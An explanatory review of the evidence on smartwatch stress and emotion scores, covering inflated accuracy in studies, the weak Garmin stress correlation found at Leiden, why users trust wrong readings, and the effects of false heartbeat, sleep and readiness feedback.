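Some of the high accuracies reported in this field are unrealistic because of how the models were trained and tested. Liu and Ning reviewed 22 studies that detect stress from skin conductance alone. In seven of them, recordings from the same people appeared in both training and testing, so the models could rely on patterns specific to those people. On one emotion dataset, accuracy was 21.6 percentage points lower when the test used only people who were not in the training data. One study reported 100% accuracy after fitting part of its method to all the data, including the labels it later tested on.

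Differences between people also reduce accuracy. A skin conductance of 8 microsiemens may be high for one wearer and normal for another. In one study that Liu and Ning describe, adjusting the features to each person's range raised accuracy from 85.3% to 94.7%. A watch can only do this after it has recorded the wearer for some time. In their own tests, Liu and Ning scaled each recording using the whole recording, which a watch showing live readings couldn't do because it wouldn't have the later data yet.

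They then tested what happens when the situation changes as well. The table gives their results for random forests as a Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing.

| Test dataset | Source of stress | Trained on other people in the same dataset | Trained on the best other dataset | Trained on the worst pair of other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | Speech and arithmetic | 0.74 | 0.39 | −0.02 |
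| AffectiveROAD | Driving | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Neuro | Physical, mental and emotional tasks | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| EmpaticaE4Stress | Simulated office work | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| MAUS | Memory task | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Every model did worse when tested on a dataset other than the one it was trained on, even when the best training dataset was chosen after seeing the results. WESAD, which at least ten of the 22 studies used, had the highest score when models were trained and tested on the same dataset, and the largest drop when they were trained on different data. Models trained on all four other datasets together scored 0.20 on WESAD. Transfer worked best between the driving and office recordings, which Liu and Ning attribute to their resemblance to everyday activity. More laboratory data may therefore help less than data from situations like the wearer's own.

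Training on labelled data from the new situation helps a lot. Liu and Ning took a neural network trained on four datasets and trained it further on other people from the fifth. Its average score rose from 0.22 to 0.41, about the same as a network trained on the fifth dataset alone. To do this for a product, its maker would have to collect labelled recordings from people who live and work like the customers.

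Daily life also contains less stress than a stress experiment. Suppose a detector catches 90% of stressed windows and correctly labels 90% of the rest as unstressed. If half the windows are stressed, 90% of its stress labels are right. If only 5% are stressed, 32% of its stress labels are right. Most rhythm alerts can be false in young people for the same reason, because the condition being detected is rare.

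### Larger models and results outside the laboratory

Since labels are scarce, some researchers first train a large model on unlabelled recordings, for example to predict the next stretch of signal from the previous one. They then adapt this "foundation model" to stress or emotion with far fewer labels. *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data* (2026) applies the idea to sweat signals, and Pulse-PPG (2025) to pulse signals recorded in the field. Liu and Ning judge that the model for sweat signals doesn't yet have a significant advantage over older methods.

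Singh and colleagues report better results for a family of models pretrained on signals paired with written descriptions. A model from this family came first in 71 of 114 comparisons where the task was to classify arousal or valence as high or low. But the family supplied seven of the 16 models compared, which gave it more chances to come first, and most of its wins required further training on labelled data from the test dataset. When the task was to classify recordings into four combinations of arousal and valence, random forests and another traditional method came first more often.

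*Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (2025) instead removes differences between individuals and keeps the patterns that accompany stress across people. Its tests cover seven datasets and focus on people with opioid use disorder, whose stress responses can change greatly with the timing of their daily medication.

The scores below are the best F1 values that *FEEL* reports for the four daily-life datasets. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive labels that are right with the share of positive cases it finds.

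| Daily-life dataset | People | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses at work | 15 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Five days of emotional experiences | 88 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Thirteen weeks at a university | 44 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Two weeks with alcohol use disorder | 11 | 0.83 | 0.47 |

Some of these F1 scores are high, but a program can get a high F1 without using the signals. If 70% of the examples are positive and the score covers only that class, always answering "positive" gets 0.82. Each figure is also the best result from many models and signal combinations.

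The odd transfer results in *FEEL* fit this concern. Models trained on daily-life data scored at best 0.49 on other daily-life data, while models trained on staged situations, such as job interviews and exercise, reached 0.88 on daily-life data. It's hard to see why training on staged situations would work better than training on daily life. Liu and Ning's finding of a consistent drop is more convincing because a model gains nothing on their measure by always giving the same answer.

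### Why joy, fear and exercise can look alike

Many researchers describe feelings by arousal and valence, which *From Stress to Affect* (Hagos and Aryal, 2026) calls the two primary dimensions of the "circumplex" model of emotion. Fear and excitement are both high in arousal, and contentment and sadness are both usually low, but the two feelings in each pair are opposite in valence.

Wearable signals are better suited to measuring arousal than to telling emotions apart. The sympathetic branch of the nervous system prepares the body for effort by speeding up the heart and activating the sweat glands, whether the person is running from a dog or waiting for a concert to start. Exercise has the same effects because the muscles need blood and the body needs cooling. An accelerometer can help identify exercise, but it can't distinguish fear from excitement in someone sitting still.

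Siepe and colleagues cite earlier daily-life studies in which wearable stress measures rose with both positive and negative feelings. The signals may still carry some information about whether a feeling is positive or negative. The systematic review on emotion regulation mentions one meta-analysis in which measures such as blood pressure gave additional clues. Few watches measure blood pressure well enough to use those clues. The review also mentions a meta-analysis in which positive emotions produced only weak bodily changes that researchers couldn't tell apart.

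*FEEL* doesn't show the expected advantage for arousal. The best arousal score was higher than the best valence score in nine datasets, lower in nine, and tied in the nurses' data. One possible reason is that many experiments confound the two. If the only unpleasant task is also the most arousing one, a model can score well on valence by detecting arousal, but it would then label the excitement of a football match as unpleasant. Unequal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant examples could also raise the valence scores. These problems don't fully explain the results, but a high valence score from such data is weak evidence that a watch can tell joy from fear.

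### Whether emotions have bodily signatures

Psychologists have argued for a century over whether a combination of signals can separate emotions that no single signal can. Under the "fingerprint" hypothesis, each emotion has its own pattern of bodily changes, consistent enough from one occasion to the next to identify it. Under the rival "population" hypothesis, the body prepares for whatever the situation demands. A person who shouts in anger would then have a different pattern from one who freezes in anger, and the patterns seen in anger would overlap with those of other emotions.

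Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, pooled 202 laboratory studies that induced emotions in healthy adults, such as with films or imagery. On average, 59% of the bodily measures increased during emotion, but the pattern of increases didn't clearly distinguish anger, fear, disgust, happiness and sadness from one another. Results for the same emotion also varied considerably between studies, and the method of inducing it explained little of that variation. One of the senior researchers, Lisa Feldman Barrett, is a leading proponent of the view that emotions have no distinct bodily fingerprints, though the analysis includes studies from all sides of that debate.

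The psychologist Robert Levenson defends fingerprints by arguing that laboratory methods such as showing photographs may be too weak to bring out the patterns, which would appear in stronger, real-life emotions. A summary of laboratory studies can't rule this out. But even if he is right, the patterns would be little help to a watch maker, because most feelings in an ordinary day are mild.

Others point to broad patterns. *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* cites evidence that the sympathetic branch dominates in fear, anxiety and anger, and the parasympathetic branch in relief, contentment and sadness. Contentment and sadness fall in the same group, so these groupings mostly separate high arousal from low arousal, and a watch relying on them couldn't tell whether its wearer was content or sad.

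Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues (2022) make a more direct challenge in *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions and manifest in basal physiology*. They argue that averaging over a whole film clip hides patterns that last only seconds. They showed 45 healthy older adults five clips of about 90 seconds each, chosen to evoke awe, sadness, amusement, disgust and nurturant love, and recorded eight measures of heartbeat, breathing, finger pulse, skin temperature and sweat. A program then sorted each second into one of five bodily states, without using information about which clip was playing.

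In the average across all participants, each clip had its own dominant state, which filled 67% to 100% of the clip. The pattern was much weaker in individuals, who spent 24% to 45% of each clip in its typical state, compared with the 20% expected from an even split among five states. The states lasted about 2.5 to 6 seconds at a time. People who felt the emotion more strongly didn't spend more time in them.

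Each emotion had only one clip, so the states might reflect the clips rather than the emotions. Pasquini and colleagues ruled out brightness, contrast and sound as explanations, but other features of the clips could still explain the states. They also think it unlikely that they have found the single fingerprint of each emotion. Even if the states are real, a score calculated from pulse alone every three minutes would miss them.

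A middle position, which *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls the prototype view, holds that bodily patterns vary within an emotion but each emotion still has a typical one. *Fear-Related Psychophysiological Patterns Are Situation and Individual Dependent*, a Northeastern University study, looked for a typical pattern within fear alone and found that the pattern depended on the person and the situation. If that holds for other emotions, a model trained on one wearer in familiar situations has a better chance of working than a universal emotion detector.

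### The Leiden study

The largest direct comparison of a consumer stress score with people's feelings comes from a project at Leiden University to build an early-warning system for depression. Students wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days and answered short surveys on their phones four times a day. Siepe and colleagues excluded students with too little data, which left 730 for the analysis of stress, 781 for tiredness and 709 for sleep.

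For stress and tiredness, the researchers averaged the watch's scores over the half hour around each survey. They then tested whether a student's score was higher than usual when the student's survey answer was higher than usual, and lower when it was lower. For sleep, they compared each night's recorded duration with the next morning's rating.

| | Statement rated from 1 to 7 | Garmin reading | Change in reading per extra point | Standardised association |
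|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | "I feel stressed right now" | Stress score, 0–100 | +0.49 points | 0.026 |
| Tiredness | "I feel tired right now" | Body Battery, 0–100 | −1.55 points | −0.082 |
| Sleep | "Last night, I slept well" | Sleep duration | +20 minutes | 0.26 |

The standardised association puts all three on one scale, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The association for stress was close to zero. A student who went from "not at all" stressed to "very much" stressed would gain only three points out of 100 on the watch's score, on average. Time of day mattered far more, with evening scores about 23 points higher than morning scores. Without time of day in the model, felt stress explained about 0.1% of the variation in the watch's score.

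The relationship between the watch's score and felt stress also varied between students. If that variation follows the bell curve that the statistical model assumes, roughly a third of students tended to get lower scores when they felt more stressed.

Body Battery did somewhat better. It fell as people tired, as it is meant to, but a typical prediction was still off by about 20 points. Sleep had the clearest association, even though sleep duration and sleep quality are different.

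Siepe and colleagues tried 15 combinations of time window and timing, and in all of them the stress score changed by only 0.17 to 0.67 per point. Using the highest score in each window, or Garmin's own stress categories, didn't produce a strong relationship either. Age, gender and depressive symptoms made no meaningful difference. The association for stress was weaker in the two groups who took part in summer, but those for tiredness and sleep were stronger, and the researchers don't know why.

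The study has limits that could hide a relationship. The students rated their stress at only 2.4 out of 7 on average, which left little variation to detect, and the project excluded people with moderate or severe mental health problems. About 42% of the watch's stress values were missing for a typical student, partly because Garmin gives no score during physical activity, so the data would omit a stressful run to an exam. The participants were also mostly young women, and results may differ in people with more severe stress. Still, the study covered 730 people wearing an ordinary watch in daily life, which is much closer to how wearers use the score than a laboratory test is.

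### Felt stress and physiological stress

Garmin's score may measure a state of the body that differs from what the students were reporting. Siepe and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say their results don't show that the score is useless or incorrect. They mention an earlier study in which the same watch model recorded higher heart rates and stress scores after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. Their bodies were probably responding to the vaccine, so the high scores weren't necessarily errors.

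Even when researchers deliberately stress volunteers in the laboratory and use good equipment, felt stress and bodily responses sometimes overlap very little. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023) likewise note in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space* that experiments have found little evidence that feelings and bodily responses correspond during emotion.

Self-reports have problems too. The Leiden students answered a single question, and "stress" might mean time pressure to one student and worry to another. Some people notice tension only when it ends. Hagos and Aryal present wearable signals as objective indicators of emotional state that avoid such biases. But Eiko Fried, one of the Leiden researchers, doubts in the university's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* that "objective" is the right word, given measurement errors and missing data.

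The two kinds of stress may be more closely related over longer periods. *Predicting stress in first-year college students using sleep data from wearable devices* followed 525 students who wore rings and completed weekly surveys. Each extra hour of average sleep was associated with 38% lower odds of moderate to high stress. Each extra beat per minute of resting heart rate was associated with 4% higher odds, and each extra 10 milliseconds of HRV with about 11% lower odds. These results suggest that the signals contain some information about how people feel, but they are based on averages over many nights, so they don't show that a watch can identify a stressful half hour.

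If the score is physiological, a fair test would compare it with a good physiological reference, which the Leiden study didn't do. Calling the score physiological therefore answers one criticism without showing that the score is accurate. It also makes the wording on the watch harder to defend, because Garmin's categories are "low", "medium" and "high" stress, and most people would take "high stress" to include how they feel. Researchers who use the same device for nurses call the output "physiological stress" and warn that posture and time of day may still affect it. Garmin's support page mentions other influences on the score, but a wearer glancing at the watch won't see them.

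Leiden University's announcement blurs the same distinction. Its headline suggests that watches may often be wrong about stress, which follows only if the score is meant to represent felt stress. It also claims that wearers rarely felt stressed when the watch indicated stress. That alone reveals little about the watch, because students who seldom feel stressed will seldom report stress, whatever the watch shows.

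A message such as "your body has been more activated than usual for the past hour" would be closer to what the device can detect. The wearer could then decide whether the cause was a deadline, a vaccine or a party.

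## Why people believe readings that are wrong

People often accept a wrong reading, even though a wearer who sees "stressed" on a watch can compare the word with how they feel. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018), a study of software that estimates emotion from writing, argues that this comparison should make wrong labels easy to catch in emotion trackers generally. But people may let a label settle what an ambiguous feeling was, or test the device in a way it can hardly fail. Some judge the device by its price and appearance, and some take a match between the reading and what they feel in their body as proof that the device is accurate.

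### Being told how one feels

*On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 188 people that found strong interest in automatic stress and emotion tracking. Many expected such a tracker to measure their emotional experience objectively. Hollis's doctoral dissertation, *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'* (2018), gives more results from the survey. Respondents chose up to three things for a device to track and gave their main reason for each. Most who chose calories or use of time wanted to reach a goal or improve. But 63% of those who chose emotion, and 42% of those who chose stress, mainly wanted to understand themselves or how the feeling related to other parts of their lives. One wrote that they sometimes couldn't tell even their own emotions. Someone who wants a tracker for that reason will probably hesitate to reject its readings.

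Hollis and colleagues then ran an experiment with 64 people. Each held a small sensor that measured skin conductance, and a watch vibrated when the conductance rose. The researchers described the signal as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or without any interpretation.

The descriptions had a statistically significant, though possibly small, effect on how participants judged their own emotions. The "stressed" version increased stress and the "engaged" version reduced it, according to the summary in *The Data-Expectation Gap* (Dritsa and Houben, 2025), a study of mismatches between smartwatch data and users' expectations. Participants described ways of testing the system but deferred to it anyway. Some set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked.

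Skin conductance mostly reflects arousal, so both descriptions plausibly fit the same signal, and the label supplied the missing information about whether the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant. The experiment is good evidence that a label can change how someone interprets an ambiguous feeling, but much weaker evidence that it could convince someone who is plainly calm that they are stressed.

People also defer to software about their personalities. *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2017) describes a 2015 study of KnowMe, a program that infers personality from social media posts. One user concluded, "that's who the system says I am". Users could correct the profile but hesitated to, even when they disagreed with it.

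Participants in such studies may give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who has just read that a vibration means stress and then has to rate their stress can guess what the experiment is about. *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (2025) interviewed people who had taken part in an emotion experiment and found that their view of the experiment shaped their emotional responses.

A follow-up in Hollis's dissertation makes this explanation somewhat less likely. 139 students used the same kind of sensor and vibrating watch during a timed test of 20 maths problems. One group read that the system's goal was to reduce stress, and a second read the same with a breathing exercise added. A third read that the goal was self-knowledge, and a fourth read no goal. If students merely echoed what they had read, the first two groups should have reported less stress than the others, but all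 four averaged between 15.4 and 15.7 on a scale from 4 to 20.

Every student read that the vibrations meant stress, and only the stated goal differed, so this isn't a failed replication of the first experiment. The students rated the sensor's accuracy at about 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5, so they didn't trust it blindly. None of the 2026 studies discussed below repeats the original comparison between "stressed" and "engaged", so the first experiment's finding still depends on 64 people and a handheld sensor.

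### Testing a meter that moved at random

Springer and colleagues built a web page with a gauge called the "E-meter". Participants wrote about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally, and the needle moved as they typed. According to a caption, an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative their writing was. In fact, the needle moved at random after every word of more than four letters, with a slight drift to one side. Because it did not move after short words such as "the", it seemed to respond only to meaningful ones.

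The 12 participants gave the meter a median accuracy rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Nearly twice as many rated it accurate as rated it inaccurate.

Many users had tested the meter, but they could take either a moving needle or a still one as evidence that it worked. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the needle rise both times, and reasoned that the algorithm associated family and trust with good things, though this person eventually decided that the meter was wrong. Another added some positive words to the end of a gloomy passage and found it "somewhat impressive" that the needle didn't respond.

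Participants also excused the meter's errors. One explained a poor match by writing, "I did not give it enough to work with". Another thought their text was nearly neutral, but the meter rated it strongly negative. Because the week had been hard, this participant seemed to conclude that the meter had detected a mood the writing didn't show.

A short calculation shows how much excuses matter. Suppose a user thinks a meter is equally likely to work, responding correctly to 90% of test words, or to be random, responding correctly to 50%. The user tries four words, and the meter gets two right and two wrong. The probability of that sequence is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0081 if the meter works and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625 if it is random. The user should now think there is only an 11% chance that it works (0.0081 ÷ (0.0081 + 0.0625)).

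If the user explains away both errors and counts only the successes, the probabilities become 0.81 and 0.25. The chance that the meter works then appears to be 76%, so four trials that were strong evidence against the meter now look like fairly good evidence for it.

A loose strap spoils a pulse reading, so a wearer who blames the strap may be right. But some wearers look for a fault only after a reading that looks wrong. If they dismiss an implausible 40 beats per minute because the strap was loose, they should also doubt a plausible 72 taken with the same loose strap.

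The study was a small pilot, and it tested judgements of writing, not body signals. The researchers recruited four participants through their own connections and changed the system after each one. The other eight were volunteers from a Reddit forum. Nobody used a working version for comparison, so there is no way to know whether participants would have rated a good algorithm higher. Luck may also explain some of the ratings, because a needle that drifts towards "negative" gives the right overall answer for anyone writing about a bad week.

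Users' own tests of real wearables have similar weaknesses. Dritsa and Houben cite a 2015 study of fitness trackers by Yang and colleagues, which found two common approaches. Some users notice whether the readings fit their experience as they go along. Others compare the tracker with a similar device or with something they can count themselves, which the study calls "folk-testing". Both approaches often lead users to the wrong conclusion about accuracy.

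Even a careful test can mislead a wearer who applies the result too widely. Counting a pulse with two fingers is easiest while sitting still, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the watch will be during a run. Comparing two watches can also mislead, because both use light at the wrist and may make the same mistake.

### Price, charts and "AI" labels

Most wearers never test their device and judge it by what they can see. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Wearing Trust*, interviewed 31 people in China aged 61 to 76 who had used a health wearable for at least four months. About half had no more than a primary-school education, and many had conditions such as heart disease, diabetes or high blood pressure.

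Before they had much experience with a device, participants judged it by its price, its brand and how medical it looked. One, choosing between two devices with similar screens, bought the one that cost about four times as much because the cheaper one would be "more like a toy". Another wouldn't use little-known brands but assumed that big ones "wouldn't cut corners".

Once participants were using a device, they paid attention to how much it seemed to be doing. One participant, whose earlier device displayed only a heart rate, found it "empty" and suspected that the data might be made up. The same person trusted a newer device with curves and segmented graphs, but admitted that they couldn't really explain what the graphs meant. Another was reassured when the numbers changed after a few steps, and suspected that slower devices weren't calculating anything. A third knew nothing about how "AI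 sleep analysis" worked but felt it was more advanced than ordinary sleep analysis.

Meng and colleagues call the underlying problem an "observability gap". Wearers can see the price, the charts and the speed of updates, but not the error rates, the missing data or the conditions in which the sensor fails, which they would need to know to decide how far to rely on a reading.

It makes some sense to judge a watch by its price. In the Thai comparison of four watches, the Apple and Garmin models measured pulse much more accurately than the two cheap ones. Garmin also measured heart rate well in the Miami cycling studies, but it had the largest average calorie error of the four brands. A brand's reputation may therefore be a fair guide to some of its readings but not others.

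A dense chart is a poor guide to accuracy. The participant who distrusted a heart rate shown on its own was doubting one of the best-supported readings. Adding a stress curve and a sleep graph would make the screen look more capable, but the evidence for those readings is weaker.

A fast update can be a sign of error. If the heart rate reading jumps as soon as someone starts walking, the watch may have picked up their steps instead of their pulse. But the wearer would think the watch was tracking their heart closely.

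It's unclear from the interviews how often these beliefs were wrong, because Meng and colleagues didn't test the devices. Some participants may have trusted an accurate watch for a bad reason. Participants were also recalling experiences that were sometimes long past. The cues that matter to older people in China may also differ from those that matter elsewhere.

Experiments on the word "AI" allow a firmer test because researchers can change the label without changing the product. In *Powered by AI*, Costa Figueiredo, Ankrah and colleagues (2023) had 298 people in the United States try a simulated fertility app for about six minutes. One version didn't mention AI, another added AI terms, and a third also explained what data the app used and how its predictions began. Participants entered invented data and never saw whether a prediction came true.

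Participants expected the versions of the app that mentioned AI to be more accurate, and were more willing to download them. They also trusted those versions more for avoiding pregnancy, but their written answers show that they wouldn't rely on the app alone for this, because the consequences of a failure were too serious. Participants also preferred the version with an explanation, so the word "AI" may not be the only reason for the higher trust.

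People's higher expectations of a device don't necessarily last once they use it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse, which the researchers described in three ways. In one condition, they called it a plain mouse. In another, they claimed that AI was predicting and correcting the cursor's movements. In the third, participants rested their free hand on a fake sensor that supposedly adjusted the mouse to their heart rate, blood oxygen and sweat. The researchers also staged a setup error to make the deception more convincing.

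Participants expected to do better with both kinds of fake support. Their speed and accuracy didn't improve, and after the task they rated the mouse no more usable and the work no easier. With 28 participants, the study could have missed small effects. Nearly all had technical backgrounds, so they may have been more skeptical than the average watch buyer.

Earlier results are mixed. Von Felten and colleagues describe a study by Kosch and colleagues in which people believed that fake AI support had improved their performance, even after they had used it and their performance hadn't improved. In a study by Langer and colleagues, people rated the same system as more competent when it was called "AI" than when it was called a "computer", but in some uses the "AI" label lowered their trust. Leffrang and Mueller found that calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed people's opinion of it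 but not how far they followed its advice.

People using a mouse can see when they miss a target, so they soon get evidence against any false expectations about the mouse. A wrong stress score gives no such visible sign of error, so an "AI" label could influence expectations of a wearable for longer. None of these experiments followed people for long enough to find out.

### Agreement with the body

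Over time, many of the older adults compared the readings with what they felt, which gave them a source of evidence that didn't depend on marketing or screen design. One ignored a poor sleep score on mornings when they felt fine but believed it when they were tired. Another decided that a heart rate reading was accurate because it was very high after exercise, when they could feel their heart beating fast. A third trusted their device more while running, when its readings seemed accurate, than while sitting, when they sometimes seemed strange.

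These rules are sensible up to a point. The person who trusted the device more when running than when sitting was adjusting trust to the function and the moment, which Lee and See call functional and temporal specificity. People can also notice gross errors from how their body feels, such as a heart rate reading of 170 when they are resting quietly. But nobody can confidently feel the difference between 150 and 170 beats a minute during a run. A pounding heart fits both numbers, so a runner may take it as confirming a reading that is 20 beats too high.

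Readings also often match how the wearer feels by chance. Suppose a wearer feels tired on 40% of mornings and the watch gives a poor sleep score on 40% of mornings, with no connection between the two. The wearer will feel tired and get a poor score on 16% of mornings (0.4 × 0.4), and feel rested and get a good score on 36% (0.6 × 0.6). The score will therefore match the wearer's feelings on 52% of mornings, or about 190 a year. A wearer who remembers the matches and dismisses the rest would think they had plenty of evidence that the score is accurate.

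Believing a score only when it matches the feeling also means that the score can't correct a mistaken feeling and can only make the wearer more certain of it. Meng and colleagues warn that when sensations are delayed, ambiguous or misleading, judging a score by whether it matches them can reinforce an error as easily as correct it.

When wearers compare a reading with how they feel, the check is even weaker if they look at the reading first, because the reading can influence the feeling. In the experiment by Hollis and colleagues, labels changed how people judged their feelings. Made-up sleep and heart-rate feedback can also affect how people feel.

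Menstrual cycle apps are a recent example. For *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy*, Zhou, Karaturhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 women who had used apps with AI predictions, which can include moods and symptoms such as anxiety or brain fog. The researchers also tracked their own moods and symptoms for eight weeks. Users interpreted what they felt in light of the predictions and doubted their own experience when the two differed, even though patchy logging can make the predictions wrong.

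A prediction can lead users to find evidence for it. A user who expects to be irritable on Thursday may notice a small annoyance that she would have forgotten on another day, and attribute it to her cycle. If she logs it, the app has one more record that fits the prediction. Zhou and colleagues cite interviews by O'Brien and Garcia Iriarte in which users whose periods didn't arrive as predicted blamed their bodies rather than the app.

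These apps mostly work from entries that users type in. The 14 interviews can't establish how common the pattern is, and the sample may not represent users in general, because the researchers recruited people with experience of AI features, partly through the first author's personal network. Still, the interviews are consistent with the 2018 experiment's main finding that feedback can change the feeling people use to judge that feedback.

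### When deference is reasonable

People who defer to a wearable's reading are not necessarily making a mistake, because their knowledge of their own emotions is limited. Hollis's dissertation reviews some of the evidence. In a 2012 study, people who were mentally busy relied on gender stereotypes to recall how they had felt only moments earlier. In a 1989 study, women recalling their moods over the previous month relied on the belief that menstruation had worsened their mood, though their daily records showed no relationship between the two. A diary would have been a better guide than memory, and a sensor that had been shown to measure mood well might be too.

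How much people should defer to a wearable over their own judgment depends on the question. A person may misremember last Tuesday's mood, blame a headache on work when the cause was a bad night, or not notice that their heart rate has been high all afternoon. It is much harder to see how someone could be wrong about whether they feel stressed right now, except by having trouble putting the feeling into words. A wearable is therefore more likely to help with bodily states and patterns over time than with how someone feels in the moment, which is what a live "stressed" label seems to describe.

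People can misjudge their own feelings, but that isn't a reason to believe a reading that is even less reliable. In the Leiden study, Garmin's stress score followed felt stress so weakly that a wearer who feels calm and sees a high score would have almost no reason to change their mind about the feeling, though they might reasonably wonder whether their body was responding to something else.

Not everyone defers to the device. Dritsa and Houben cite research on exercise by Lomborg and colleagues, in which people who were highly aware of their bodies trusted their sensations over the data and used the device mainly to confirm what they already thought. In Dritsa and Houben's own small field study, users who were certain of their feelings also trusted themselves, and some users felt that a positive reading invalidated a bad experience. This is consistent with the 2018 experiment if labels most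 influence people who are unsure what they feel. Those people are also the least able to notice when a label is wrong, and, judging by the survey, self-understanding is a common reason for wanting an emotion tracker.

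## What false or alarming readings do to mood, sleep and use of medical care

A wrong reading can change how a person feels, what they do and how much medical care they seek, but these effects don't always occur together. Someone may feel tired after seeing a bad sleep score without reacting any more slowly, and someone who feels calm may still see a doctor because of an alert. The best evidence about feelings comes from experiments with deliberately false feedback, because researchers assign the readings at random. Evidence about medical care comes mostly from comparing people who chose to wear a device with people who didn't, which is much harder to interpret.

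### False heartbeats

In *Cognitive Effects of False Heart-Rate Feedback* (1966), Stuart Valins showed male students slides of semi-nude women while playing sounds the students falsely believed were their own heartbeats. For half of the slides, the sounds sped up or slowed down. The students rated the women on those slides as more attractive, even when the supposed heart rate had fallen. They seem to have taken any change as a sign that they were reacting, and then looked for the reason in the picture.

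A year later, Valins and Ray tried the same idea on fear. People who were afraid of snakes looked at pictures of them while hearing a false heartbeat that stayed steady, as if the snakes had no effect. They then went closer to a live snake than a comparison group did. This result matters more than a rating of a photograph because it concerns behaviour, but several later attempts to reproduce it failed.

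*EmotionCheck* (Costa, Adams and colleagues, 2016) tested false heartbeat feedback at the wrist. Its 67 volunteers wore a watch-like device during a stressful task. Some felt a slow pulsing vibration and believed it was their own heartbeat. They reported less anxiety than people who felt no vibration, people who felt their true heart rate, and people who felt the slow vibration but didn't take it for a heartbeat. With about 17 people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and an hour in a laboratory can't show whether it would last over weeks of daily wear.

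People may not need to believe a false reading for a wearable to calm them. In *The calming effect of a new wearable device during the anticipation of public speech* (2017), Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues told all participants that a wristband was measuring their blood pressure. For half of them, it also vibrated like a heartbeat. That half reported less anxiety while waiting to give a speech, and their sweat response rose less. A slow rhythm on the skin might therefore calm people the way slow music does.

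### Sham sleep scores

Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) ran the sleep experiment closest to real wearable use, reported in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*. They gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that appeared to measure their sleep. The next morning, the watch showed invented feedback, good for 31 of them and bad for 32. By evening, the people given bad feedback felt less alert and more tired.

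The good-feedback group scored 0.79 standard deviations higher on alertness than the bad-feedback group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the good-feedback group would feel more alert than a random person from the bad-feedback group about 71% of the time, compared with 50% if the feedback had no effect. The gap in tiredness was 0.55 standard deviations, which means the person from the bad-feedback group would feel more tired about 65% of the time. These are large effects for one morning's message. But every participant got either good or bad feedback, so the experiment can't separate the harm of a bad score from the benefit of a good one.

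On a computer test of vigilance, the two groups differed by only 0.12 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, although a study of this size could have missed a moderate effect. The feedback had a clearer effect on how well people thought they were functioning than on how well they actually functioned.

Other experiments did find changes in performance. Draganich and Erdal (2014), in *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, ran two studies with 164 people in total. They told some that dream (REM) sleep had made up 28.7% of their night, above average, and others that it had made up only 16.2%. The invented figure predicted scores on a mental arithmetic test and a word-finding test, but not on two other tests, only one of which the researchers had expected to be unaffected. *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* (2020) describes a study of 16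 people that the researchers call exploratory. They altered bedroom clocks so that participants misjudged whether they had spent five or eight hours in bed.

A single bad sleep score doesn't seem to disturb sleep over the following nights. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) had people keep a sleep diary for a week and then emailed them a score supposedly calculated from it. Some received 92 out of 100 with a smiling face, and others 22 with an unhappy one. Among the 46 people with complete data, the groups didn't differ significantly in racing thoughts at bedtime, anxiety or how they slept over the next week.

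This study measured different things from the insomnia experiment, so it isn't a failed replication. It also used one email, while a watch delivers a score every morning. Robson and colleagues speculate that healthy sleepers may have a buffer against bad news about sleep. Their own data make this doubtful, because the volunteers described themselves as good sleepers but averaged 9.3 on a questionnaire where scores above 5 usually indicate poor sleep.

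False readiness scores affected how runners felt and how they rated their performance in Carnes (2026), *Are Predictive Metrics by Wearables “Unproductive”?* Nineteen recreational runners completed three 5-kilometre time trials. Before two of them, a fake prototype wearable appeared to analyse each runner and then gave a scripted result, good before one trial and bad before the other. After the good result, runners felt readier, found the second kilometre easier and ran the fourth about five seconds faster. They also rated their performance at 86 out of 100, compared with 74 after the bad result. Their overall times were about the same. A runner's sense of how well a run went is therefore not an independent check on a readiness score, because the score can influence it.

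### Orthosomnia

In 2017, the sleep researcher Kelly Glazer Baron and her colleagues introduced the word "orthosomnia" for a preoccupation with perfect sleep data. They described three patients who sought treatment for complaints based on their sleep trackers. One slept deeply during a night of brain-wave monitoring in a laboratory, but she wanted to know why her Fitbit still showed poor sleep.

Baron and colleagues worried that some patients who use sleep trackers spend extra time in bed to raise the number on the tracker. This can make insomnia worse, because people who lie awake longer come to associate the bed with being awake. Standard insomnia treatment often shortens the time in bed.

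The cases show that the problem can occur and suggest how it might develop, but they do not show how common it is. A sleep clinic sees people who already sleep badly, and its doctors write up the patients they find unusual. Three such patients could turn up whether the problem affects one tracker user in a hundred or one in a million. The cases also do not establish that the trackers caused the trouble, since an anxious perfectionist with insomnia might otherwise have fixated on the bedroom clock.

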